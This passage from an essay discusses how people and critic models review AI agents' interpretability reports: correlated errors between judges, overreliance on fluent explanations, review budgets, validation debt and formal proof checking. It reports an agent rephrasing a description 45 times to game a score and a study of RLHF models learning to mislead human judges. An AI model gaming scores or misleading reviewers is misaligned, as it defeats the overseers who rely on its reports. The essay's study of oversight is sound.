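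Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers. Each judge gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. It also marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. By the same logic, a critic weaker than the agent would raise false alarms about the agent's best work.

Polling many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,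 Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

votes. The nine model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2. Further judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one.

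### A more accurate critic or a less similar one

Choosing a critic from a different model family may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights on the same true and false claims, and read their verdicts from both their answers and their internal activity. With one way of reading the activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading it, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

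The explanation lies in a formula. If two models accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the fraction that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent and the critic each accept 20% of false claims. Both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 9.8% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. The false claims in a report are usually ones that the agent has already accepted, and with that correlation the critic passes 49% of those (9.8/20). Its false-pass rate, the probability that it passes a false claim, is therefore more than twice the 20% that would be measured in a test on unrelated claims.

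| Critic | Accepts, of all false claims | Error correlation with the agent | Passes, of the agent's false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 49% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 41% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 48% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 32% |

Switching to a critic from another model family helps if the new critic is as accurate as the old one, but a small loss of accuracy cancels nearly all the gain. The last row may be optimistic, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors. Gorbett and colleagues, whose experiment had models judge fixed claims, warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

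They suggest an easy way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A reviewer gives both models a claim and its opposite in separate sessions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For a circuit, the pair could be "Ablating this head lowers the logit difference by more than 0.1 on these prompts" and its negation. In the experiment, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. This check can't reveal an error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

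### When the judge rewards the worse explanation

A model that scores explanations can also give the better one a lower score. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied descriptions of features in Gemma-2-2B from three sources: interpretability experts, an agent that could run experiments, and Delphi, a standard tool that describes a feature from examples that activate it. They gave each description a detection score, which measures how accurately a language model that reads the description can predict which sentences will activate the feature. On 27 features, the experts' descriptions averaged 58.0%, the agent's 80.9% and Delphi's 85.1%.

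The experts had tried to cover weak activations as well as the strongest ones. The strongest make up less than 2% of the total but often look much tidier. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5%. The expert's version added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Another expert recognised that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, the scoring model had trouble turning descriptions with qualifications into predictions.

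The low scores don't prove that the experts were right, because Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria by which the human descriptions count as better, and a description that nobody can use for prediction has a real weakness. But one expert description scored 30.5%, worse than guessing, even though it had proved accurate when people tested it by hand. High scores were not reliable either. When the researchers examined Delphi's descriptions of 50 features, 19 failed their criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring, so self-preference or a shared style could have contributed to the gap.

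The scores also changed how the agent worked. In one run, it rephrased a description 45 times to try to improve the score by 2%, without investigating further. It rarely altered a feature to see the effect on the model's output, although it could, because what it learned that way did not raise its score. If a critic used similar criteria, an agent might get a better review by dropping a true qualification from a role claim, such as "unless both names occur twice".

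### Working rules

1. Demand a runnable counterexample with each criticism. A critic that objects to the average in an ablation should supply a script that repeats the test with the three-name average and prints both results. The reviewer must still read the script, since the critic can choose a bad average too. If an objection concerns wording, the critic should quote the sentence and the logged result that contradicts it. Objections with neither kind of evidence can wait, unless they concern a load-bearing claim.

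2. Use a different model family, provided that the critic is about as accurate as the best one from the agent's own family. Start it in a fresh session, and don't tell it which model wrote the report.

3. Measure the critic on planted faults. Put known errors into some reports, leave others untouched, and count both the errors that the critic finds and those it invents. *FLAWS* inserts errors into papers automatically, which saves preparation. The number of errors matters: if a critic finds 12 of 20, its true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. Copy mistakes that agents have really made, such as using only the first 20 examples, because a critic is likely to do worse on those than on errors that a person thought up.

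4. Take the lower of two judges' scores. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when they scored HyVE's descriptions. They considered it worse to give credit for a wrong mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete description, and a judge that favours its own work can't raise the lower score alone. The results agreed well with human ratings, at 0.76 after correcting for chance. Those judges could compare each description with the known answer, which a critic of a new circuit can't do. The rule also creates more work. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims and their mistakes are independent, a reviewer with 100 sound claims will have to recheck about 19 of them instead of 10.

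## Why reviewers trust fluent reports too much

Every check described so far ends with a person deciding whether to accept a claim, and people sometimes decide wrongly. Like a critic, a reviewer has a false-pass rate. A reviewer also has a false-alarm rate, the share of true claims they reject. Good writing can raise the false-pass rate even when the evidence is no better.

Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong answer when one would have rejected that answer working alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) measured it as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accepted. This measure overstates the problem somewhat, because some people would have made the same mistake without help. Participants chose among four maze exits, so someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the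 time. A comparison group that works without the AI can show how many of the mistakes the AI caused.

Automation bias is the broader habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Researchers can measure it by giving some people an unreliable aid and others none, then counting how often people follow wrong advice and how often they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A reviewer makes the second kind of error when they never think about the MLP layers because the agent's report doesn't mention them.

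### Charts that made sense to people

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use charts that show how each input affects a model's predictions. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which put a spike in the chart at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names.

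Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked about each one directly and counted any sign of confusion as noticing it. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model about as ready for use.

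*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared such tools with ordinary code and data in an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools took more mental effort and didn't solve the problem. More experienced people were somewhat harder to fool in the 2020 study, but not in this one.

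The researchers attribute this to satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. The passenger was travelling first class, so changing the age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, even though it sounds as if it should. Similarly, a report on a circuit might claim that an attention head copies names and show a picture of the head attending to "Mary". The picture fits the claim so well that the reader may not ask whether anyone tested it.

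### Wrong answers that people find convincing

Developers often train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The table gives the share of wrong answers that these judges accepted.

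| Task and training signal | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, scored by a model of people's verdicts on this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by the two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Their wrong answers about passages became more consistent and included more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so the students fell back on running a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

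The claim about training is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original result. They don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

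Their criticism is about the training, so the human verdicts are still informative. Even before training, people accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. The readers had three minutes, so they had to rely largely on how convincing the answer sounded. Reviewers of agents' reports will be in a similar position if they have 20 minutes for a report that needs two hours.

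### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and an explanation helps only if it reduces that effort enough. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who solved mazes with an AI that was right 80% of the time.

Highlighting the AI's proposed path through the maze reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, but made no clear difference on small or medium ones. People could check a highlighted path through a large maze much faster than they could solve the maze themselves. Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right, up...") was no better than no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue where the path went through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.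 Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

A reviewer who weighs effort in this way will check a claim only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is false, L is the time the reviewer would lose by missing the error, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 5% of an agent's claims are false, and that missing one would cost three hours later. The expected loss is nine minutes, so the reviewer will run a two-minute script but skip a 20-minute ablation test. If other people bear the cost of the error, even the script may not seem worth running. And as agents improve, p falls and reviewers have less reason to check anything.

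In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did better together in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

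Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the short evidence that confirms a "yes" answer to a problem in NP. Explanations have the same limit as that evidence, since a highlighted path can prove that a maze has an exit, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none. For an agent's report, the nearest thing to a highlighted path is a command that reruns an ablation and prints the result beside the reported number. A paragraph describing which values the agent replaced, and at which tokens, may contain the same information, but it is more like a written description of the path, which is harder to check. Fok and Weld's argument also suggests that reviewers will overrely most on claims about a head's role, since no single command can settle them.

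### Experts reading AI-written research

Recent studies of experts suggest that some reviewers are suspicious enough but look in the wrong places. In the planted-error test by Queen and colleagues, the four researchers who had only the paper and code reported 21 problems between them, but only one matched one of the 36 planted errors. The four who also had the trace and an AI assistant reported 33, of which 14 matched. Some of the unmatched problems may have been real faults. Even with the trace and the assistant, each person found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

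Experts do catch errors that are easy to look up. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They caught several invented or inaccurate quotations, and one expert searched a paper and its supplement for a term the AI had discussed and found it in neither. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that experts caught an onset time of 11 hours that should have been 7, and a claimed link between dose and response that did not exist. But these examples can't show how many errors the experts missed.

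A familiar technical term can hide a bad method even from an expert who is following the work. Queen and colleagues describe a genetics project in which a computational biologist directed an agent between rounds of analysis. The agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose by duplication of the same ancestral gene. It did so by grouping genes whose names began with the same letters, and a later audit found that this method had undermined one round's conclusion. Calling an attention head a "name mover" could hide a bad test in the same way.

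Very little of this evidence comes from interpretability researchers. The most direct is from Bai and colleagues, whose evaluation agent found 51 faults that three experts had missed, but all three were co-authors. The experts also did not review the same work without the agent's prose, so we can't tell whether fluent writing caused the misses. None of these experiments measured how often interpretability researchers accept mechanism claims with known errors. The participants were mostly online workers solving mazes, students judging programs and practitioners reading charts about income. Interpretability researchers know more and usually have more time, but mechanism claims are harder to check than mazes, so the false-pass rate could be higher or lower than in these studies.

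### Reviewers who reject sound work

Distrust causes errors too. Two of the 11 data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed underused the charts, one after failing to understand how the tool calculated its scores. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work on "forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see an AI's explanation. These made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they did no better overall than without the AI.

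Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates a reviewer's skill from their suspicion. It measures skill as

d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. If the reviewer becomes more suspicious and rejects 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones, d′ is still about 1.8.

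If 6 of the 120 claims in the invented report are false, more suspicious reviewers catch about one more false claim on average, but they also reject about 23 more sound ones. Clearing up those false alarms would take more than seven hours at 20 minutes each. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore achieve little unless they also get better evidence or an easier way to check it.

### What might help

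Reviewers can write down the result they expect before they read the report. This should take about 15 minutes for a few claims that the conclusion depends on. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it, which is a reason to predict first. But this evidence is indirect, and a wrong prediction can lead a reviewer to reject a true result. For example, a reviewer who expected the logit difference to fall sharply without the three name movers might well reject the true result that it fell by only 5%.

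The best evidence for looking at raw data before prose is a 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which people who worked from code and data were more accurate than people who had charts, but took about five times as long. The experiment compared having charts with not having them and didn't test the order in which people saw things. To limit the extra time, a reviewer could look at the results for individual prompts before reading what the agent wrote about them, but only for claims that the report's conclusions depend on.

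Agents' reports should also list failed tests next to the claims they tested. The blue highlighting in the maze study did something similar, and it eliminated overreliance. But the researchers knew exactly where each path went wrong. An agent can mark only the failures it has noticed, so a report that lists a few could make a reviewer too confident about the other claims.

Planted errors can test a reviewer just as they test a critic. A colleague changes a few claims in a copy of the report, keeps a list of the changes, and restores the original afterwards. A single report gives a poor estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds four of five planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. If the reviewer finds 32 of 40 across eight reports, the range narrows to between 64% and 91%.

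Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI reviewers to find. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. A test for human reviewers should therefore include deletions, such as removing the line that says which sentences the agent averaged over. It should also include mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model what the test is for. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but none of these studies tested that.

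None of these studies varied the number of reports per reviewer either, so the argument for limiting that number is based only on arithmetic. At the 2.2 hours per output that Bai and colleagues measured, one person can review about 18 reports in a 40-hour week. If agents produce 100, that person has 24 minutes for each and will have to judge many of them by how they read. It would be better to review 18 properly and label the other 82 as unreviewed.

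## Dividing a reviewer's hours among the checks

The number of reports one person can review properly depends on how much time each one needs, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. The same 120 claims need much less checking in a note about what to study next than in an argument for releasing a model.

### What a review costs

The cost of checking one report has three parts:

total cost = S + n × c + p × m × L

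S is the set-up time, n the number of tests and c the time per test. The last part is the expected loss from a false main conclusion in the report passing the tests. The conclusion is false with probability p, a false conclusion passes with probability m, and L is the time people lose if they discover the mistake later instead of now. L should include the losses of everyone who relies on the report. All times are in hours of skilled work.

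Each extra test adds checking time and lowers the expected loss, so checking is worthwhile as long as the next hour reduces that loss by more than an hour. The early hours usually achieve the most. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of people who hand tasks to an AI. There, a little effort catches the conspicuous errors, and deeper checks, such as recomputing a result independently, take more and more effort.

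The table assumes a 30% chance that the conclusion is false, and that each hour of checking halves the chance of missing this.

| Loss if people rely on a false conclusion | Expected loss without checking | Full hours worth spending | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 0 | 1.5 hours |
| 100 hours | 30 hours | 4 | 1.9 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 11 | 1.5 hours |

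In the second row, the fourth hour saves 1.9 hours, but a fifth would save only 0.9 hours. In the first row, even the first hour would save only 45 minutes.

Making the stakes a hundred times higher adds only seven hours of checking, which seems too few for a serious decision. The increase is small because the calculation assumes that enough checking will find any mistake. If replays and ablations can't detect 20% of the possible mistakes, about 600 hours of expected loss remain in the last row however long the reviewer continues. The reviewer should then switch to a different kind of check.

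### When redoing the work is cheaper

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that checkers have to reconstruct reasoning they would have built up along the way if they had done the analysis themselves. Redoing an analysis can therefore take less work than checking it.

Let C be the hours that checking takes, including set-up, and R the hours that redoing the analysis takes. Let f be the chance that the check finds a fault so serious that the reviewer has to redo the analysis anyway. Checking then costs C + f × R on average. If both options leave the same risk of error, redoing the analysis is cheaper when

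R < C / (1 − f)

With an eight-hour check and a 25% chance of a serious fault, the break-even point is 10.7 hours. If the agent's work fails 80% of the time, the break-even point rises to 40 hours, so it makes little sense to check such an agent's work on anything a person could do within a working week. Redoing the work may also carry less risk of accepting a false conclusion. If it lowers that risk by two percentage points, and a false conclusion would waste 100 hours, C effectively grows from eight hours to ten and the break-even point rises from 10.7 hours to 13.3.

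A reviewer can decide claim by claim whether to check the agent's work or redo it. Checking is usually faster for a whole circuit, which can take weeks to find by hand. For a single ablation, redoing the work is often faster, because a reviewer with working code can write a new test in 20 minutes but may need two hours to understand the agent's script.

In the model by Huang and colleagues, the best choice switches abruptly between doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks. Two people with nearly equal skill at checking can therefore behave very differently. A better AI can make some people's results worse, because checking less becomes rational for them.

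### A budget for the 120-claim report

In this plan, software replays all 40 records in the invented report. Six of the 20 load-bearing claims are among these records, so the reviewer tests the other 14 by hand. That leaves 66 claims, and the reviewer tests 33 of them, chosen at random. At 10 minutes a test, the 47 tests take 7.8 hours.

| Step | Human time |
|---|---|
| Split the report into claims, mark the load-bearing ones and set up the code | 90 minutes |
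| Replay the 40 records and look into any mismatches | 30 minutes |
| Test 14 load-bearing claims | 140 minutes |
| Test 33 randomly chosen claims | 330 minutes |
| Settle ten objections from a critic that has read the code and trace | 80 minutes |
| Total | 670 minutes (11.2 hours) |
| Optional: compare the report with one independent rerun | 60 minutes |

If every check passes and the checks are reliable, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than five of the 120 claims are false. If the reviewer instead checked 47 claims chosen purely at random and all passed, they could only say with the same confidence that fewer than six are false.

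Ten minutes is realistic for a causal claim if the reviewer already has working code and runs the tests in batches, but it is far too short for most role claims. Allowing two hours for each of the three load-bearing role claims brings the total to nearly 17 hours. Allowing two hours for each of the plan's role claims, of which there are about 11, brings it to more than 31 hours.

Under the cost model, the extra time is best spent on just those three. If a load-bearing claim has a 5% chance of being false, and the error would waste 100 hours of people's time, a test that catches it saves five hours on average. An ordinary claim with the same 5% chance might take an hour to correct later, so testing it takes ten minutes and saves an average of three. The random sample is useful mainly for what it reveals about the untested claims, such as that one script produced a dozen of them. A reviewer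 who is short of time should cut the sample first, which means giving up the statement about 95% confidence.

The experts who reviewed research outputs for Bai and colleagues had a different job, which took them an average of 2.2 hours. Divided among the 47 tests, that time would allow less than three minutes each. The experts instead filled in a checklist of at most 23 yes-or-no items, most of them about the output as a whole. A finding had to hold for only one new example, for instance, to pass the item on new inputs. Another item was whether the tests confirmed what each component does, which an expert could often judge by reading the agent's tests without designing any.

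### Low-stakes notes and safety decisions

A note that suggests which attention heads to study next might waste five hours if it is wrong, and the next experiment will probably expose the mistake. Half an hour is enough to run an automatic search of the logs, read what it flags and look at the raw outputs behind the main number. The reviewer should label everything else as untested.

At the other extreme, a company might want to release a model because an agent reports that disabling one circuit stops the model from giving dangerous instructions. The reviewer should then test all 80 claims that are not records, first rewriting any claim that "no other head matters" so that it can be tested. At two hours for each of the 20 role claims and 20 minutes for each of the other 60, this takes 60 hours. The remaining effort should go to finding mistakes these tests would miss. One person can write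 prompts intended to break the claim, another can redo the most important experiment without seeing the agent's code, and several reruns can start from the question alone.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes another safeguard for AI companies, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research for perhaps 90 minutes. For a circuit report, the auditors might ask why the agent averaged over a particular set of sentences. The people being questioned could use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody could. The number of audits would be fixed, so the auditors would choose some projects for their importance, some because of signs of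 weak review, and some at random. The proposal has not had a real trial. A team can also understand an experiment thoroughly and still be wrong about what it shows.

### Cheap reports and validation debt

Agents can produce explanations for very little money. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid $0.39 to $1.70 for each feature their agent explained, with runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues estimate the fees for running HyVE on all 84 of their circuits:

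| Model running HyVE | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.5 million | 2.9 million | $147.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7 million | 2.4 million | $77.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.8 million | 0.7 million | $33.81 |

Reviewing 84 explanations at an hour each would take more than two working weeks. At $60 an hour, that would cost $5,040, or 34 times the largest of these bills. The circuits averaged fewer than two components, so a report on 26 heads would cost more to produce, but it would also take longer to review.

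Goodfire calls a backlog of unreviewed work "validation debt". The debt is deep for software, which people may no longer be able to change without agents, and shallow for experiments, which don't hold up related research. But shallow debt can become deep. If a team builds a safety monitor around attention heads identified in an unreviewed report, it can't easily discard the report later.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that organisations will use unverified work instead of slowing down when review is scarce. A software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.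 Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company increasingly relied on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
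| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving it. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same authors.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. Software also has automatic tests, which most mechanism claims lack, so a research group that reviewed this way would have less protection. The figures come from one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools. However, Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human comments per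 line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026, both for changes with signs of AI use and for those without.

He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity along with output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A research group could likewise set the level of review before an agent starts work, when nobody yet has a result they want to believe. The group should also publish its checks with the report. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) notes that every later reader has to repeat the work of verification. If a set of ready-made tests saves 20 readers half an hour each, it saves ten hours in total.

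### What to check first

The best first check is a quick one with a good chance of ending the review. Suppose the half-hour replay has a 20% chance of exposing a fatal fault. Doing it before the other nine hours of work, rather than after, saves 1.8 hours on average.

| Order | Check | End the review if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the main experiments in the log | No run matches a main result, or the agent invented the data |
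| 2 | Compare the main conclusion with the result behind it | The result contradicts the conclusion |
| 3 | Replay the records | A main result does not reproduce, or its code is missing |
| 4 | Settle the critic's objections | A method behind most of the claims is wrong |
| 5 | Test the load-bearing claims | One of them is false |
| 6 | Test the random sample | More claims are false than the reviewer decided in advance to tolerate |
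| 7 | Compare the report with the rerun | The conclusions differ and the agent's choices can't be justified |

The critic comes before the new tests because its objections can show which tests to run. An agent can start the rerun on the first day and work unattended, so only the comparison has to wait until the end.

Most faults should not end a review. The evaluation agent built by Bai and colleagues failed all 20 agent-written outputs for not reporting uncertainty properly, so a reviewer who stopped at any fault would have finished none of them. A missing error bar is easy to add, but missing code is more serious because nobody can rerun the analysis. In one human-written project, the evaluator found no code for two of the reported analyses.

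When a review ends early, the agent can revise the report for a few dollars and submit it again. If the review misses a fatal fault 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits five faulty versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted. The reviewer should keep a record of rejected versions and draw a new sample each time. Repeated rejections also raise f in the break-even formula, and after two or three it may be cheaper to redo the analysis.

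## What computer-assisted proofs show about checking machine work

Mathematicians already rely on machine-written proofs far longer than any agent's report. They don't have to sample the steps or redo the work, because a program checks every step. This method took decades to develop, and people still do some of the checking.

### Proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed by hand that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that it could contain none of them, because a map that did could be reduced to a smaller one that also needs five colours. This took the computer more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat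 the work by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem on the grounds that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, that is, to read it through and see that it works. Tymoczko thought that accepting this proof changed the meaning of "proof", because the theorem now rested partly on a computer experiment.

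But mathematicians also take some human proofs on trust. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Scientific American (2015), its proof is 10,000 to 15,000 pages long, spread across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use its history to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

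Ordinary review can cope badly with a proof of this kind, as it did with the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share that a grocer's pile of oranges fills. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof that ran to hundreds of pages and relied on gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

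Both results now have proofs that a computer has checked in full. Georges Gonthier finished one for the four-colour theorem in 2005. It covers both the computation and the reasoning that Appel and Haken did by hand. Hales started the Flyspeck project to do the same for the Kepler conjecture, and the team completed it in 2014.

### How a small checker replaces trust in the prover

Gonthier and the Flyspeck team used proof assistants, programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The most popular one today is Lean, which dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

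A person or an AI can search for a Lean proof in any way, but the search must end in a proof object, a complete record of the steps. A separate program called the kernel checks the record, accepting each step only if it fits one of a fixed set of rules. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* (Naskrecki) gives examples from a small teaching system. A proof of "if A, then B" must contain a derivation of B that uses nothing beyond A and what is already known. A proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true of every whole number, must show that it holds for zero and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. If either part is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the rest looks.

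The checker in Naskrecki's notes has 234 lines, so one person can read all of it. Lean's kernel is larger but works on the same principle. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the system's soundness doesn't depend on the tools that help people write proofs, and that anyone can export a proof object and check it later on another machine. The result is therefore no less certain if the proof's author was careless, lucky or dishonest.

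### Two very long proofs from 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of it in 1993. Several mathematicians reviewed the proof intensively, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published that September, it has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher supervised the agents and occasionally gave high-level instructions about what to prove next. Nobody is likely to read a proof that long in full, but Lean has checked it.

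A month later the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the proof has 43.1 million lines. The work confirmed the theorem but exposed many errors in published arguments that mathematicians had accepted, mostly minor ones such as misprints and missing conditions. In 34 places the formal proof differed more seriously from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and used a different route.

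### What people still had to check

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a community effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

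Anthropic avoided this problem by using a program to confirm that its theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Axiom's theorem is much harder to check because it depends on definitions of 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and has not met anyone who claims to have checked the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition left out one of the groups, for example, the list would be incomplete and the theorem would be false. But a proof wouldn't reveal every mistake, since a definition that was too broad could make the theorem weaker and still provable.

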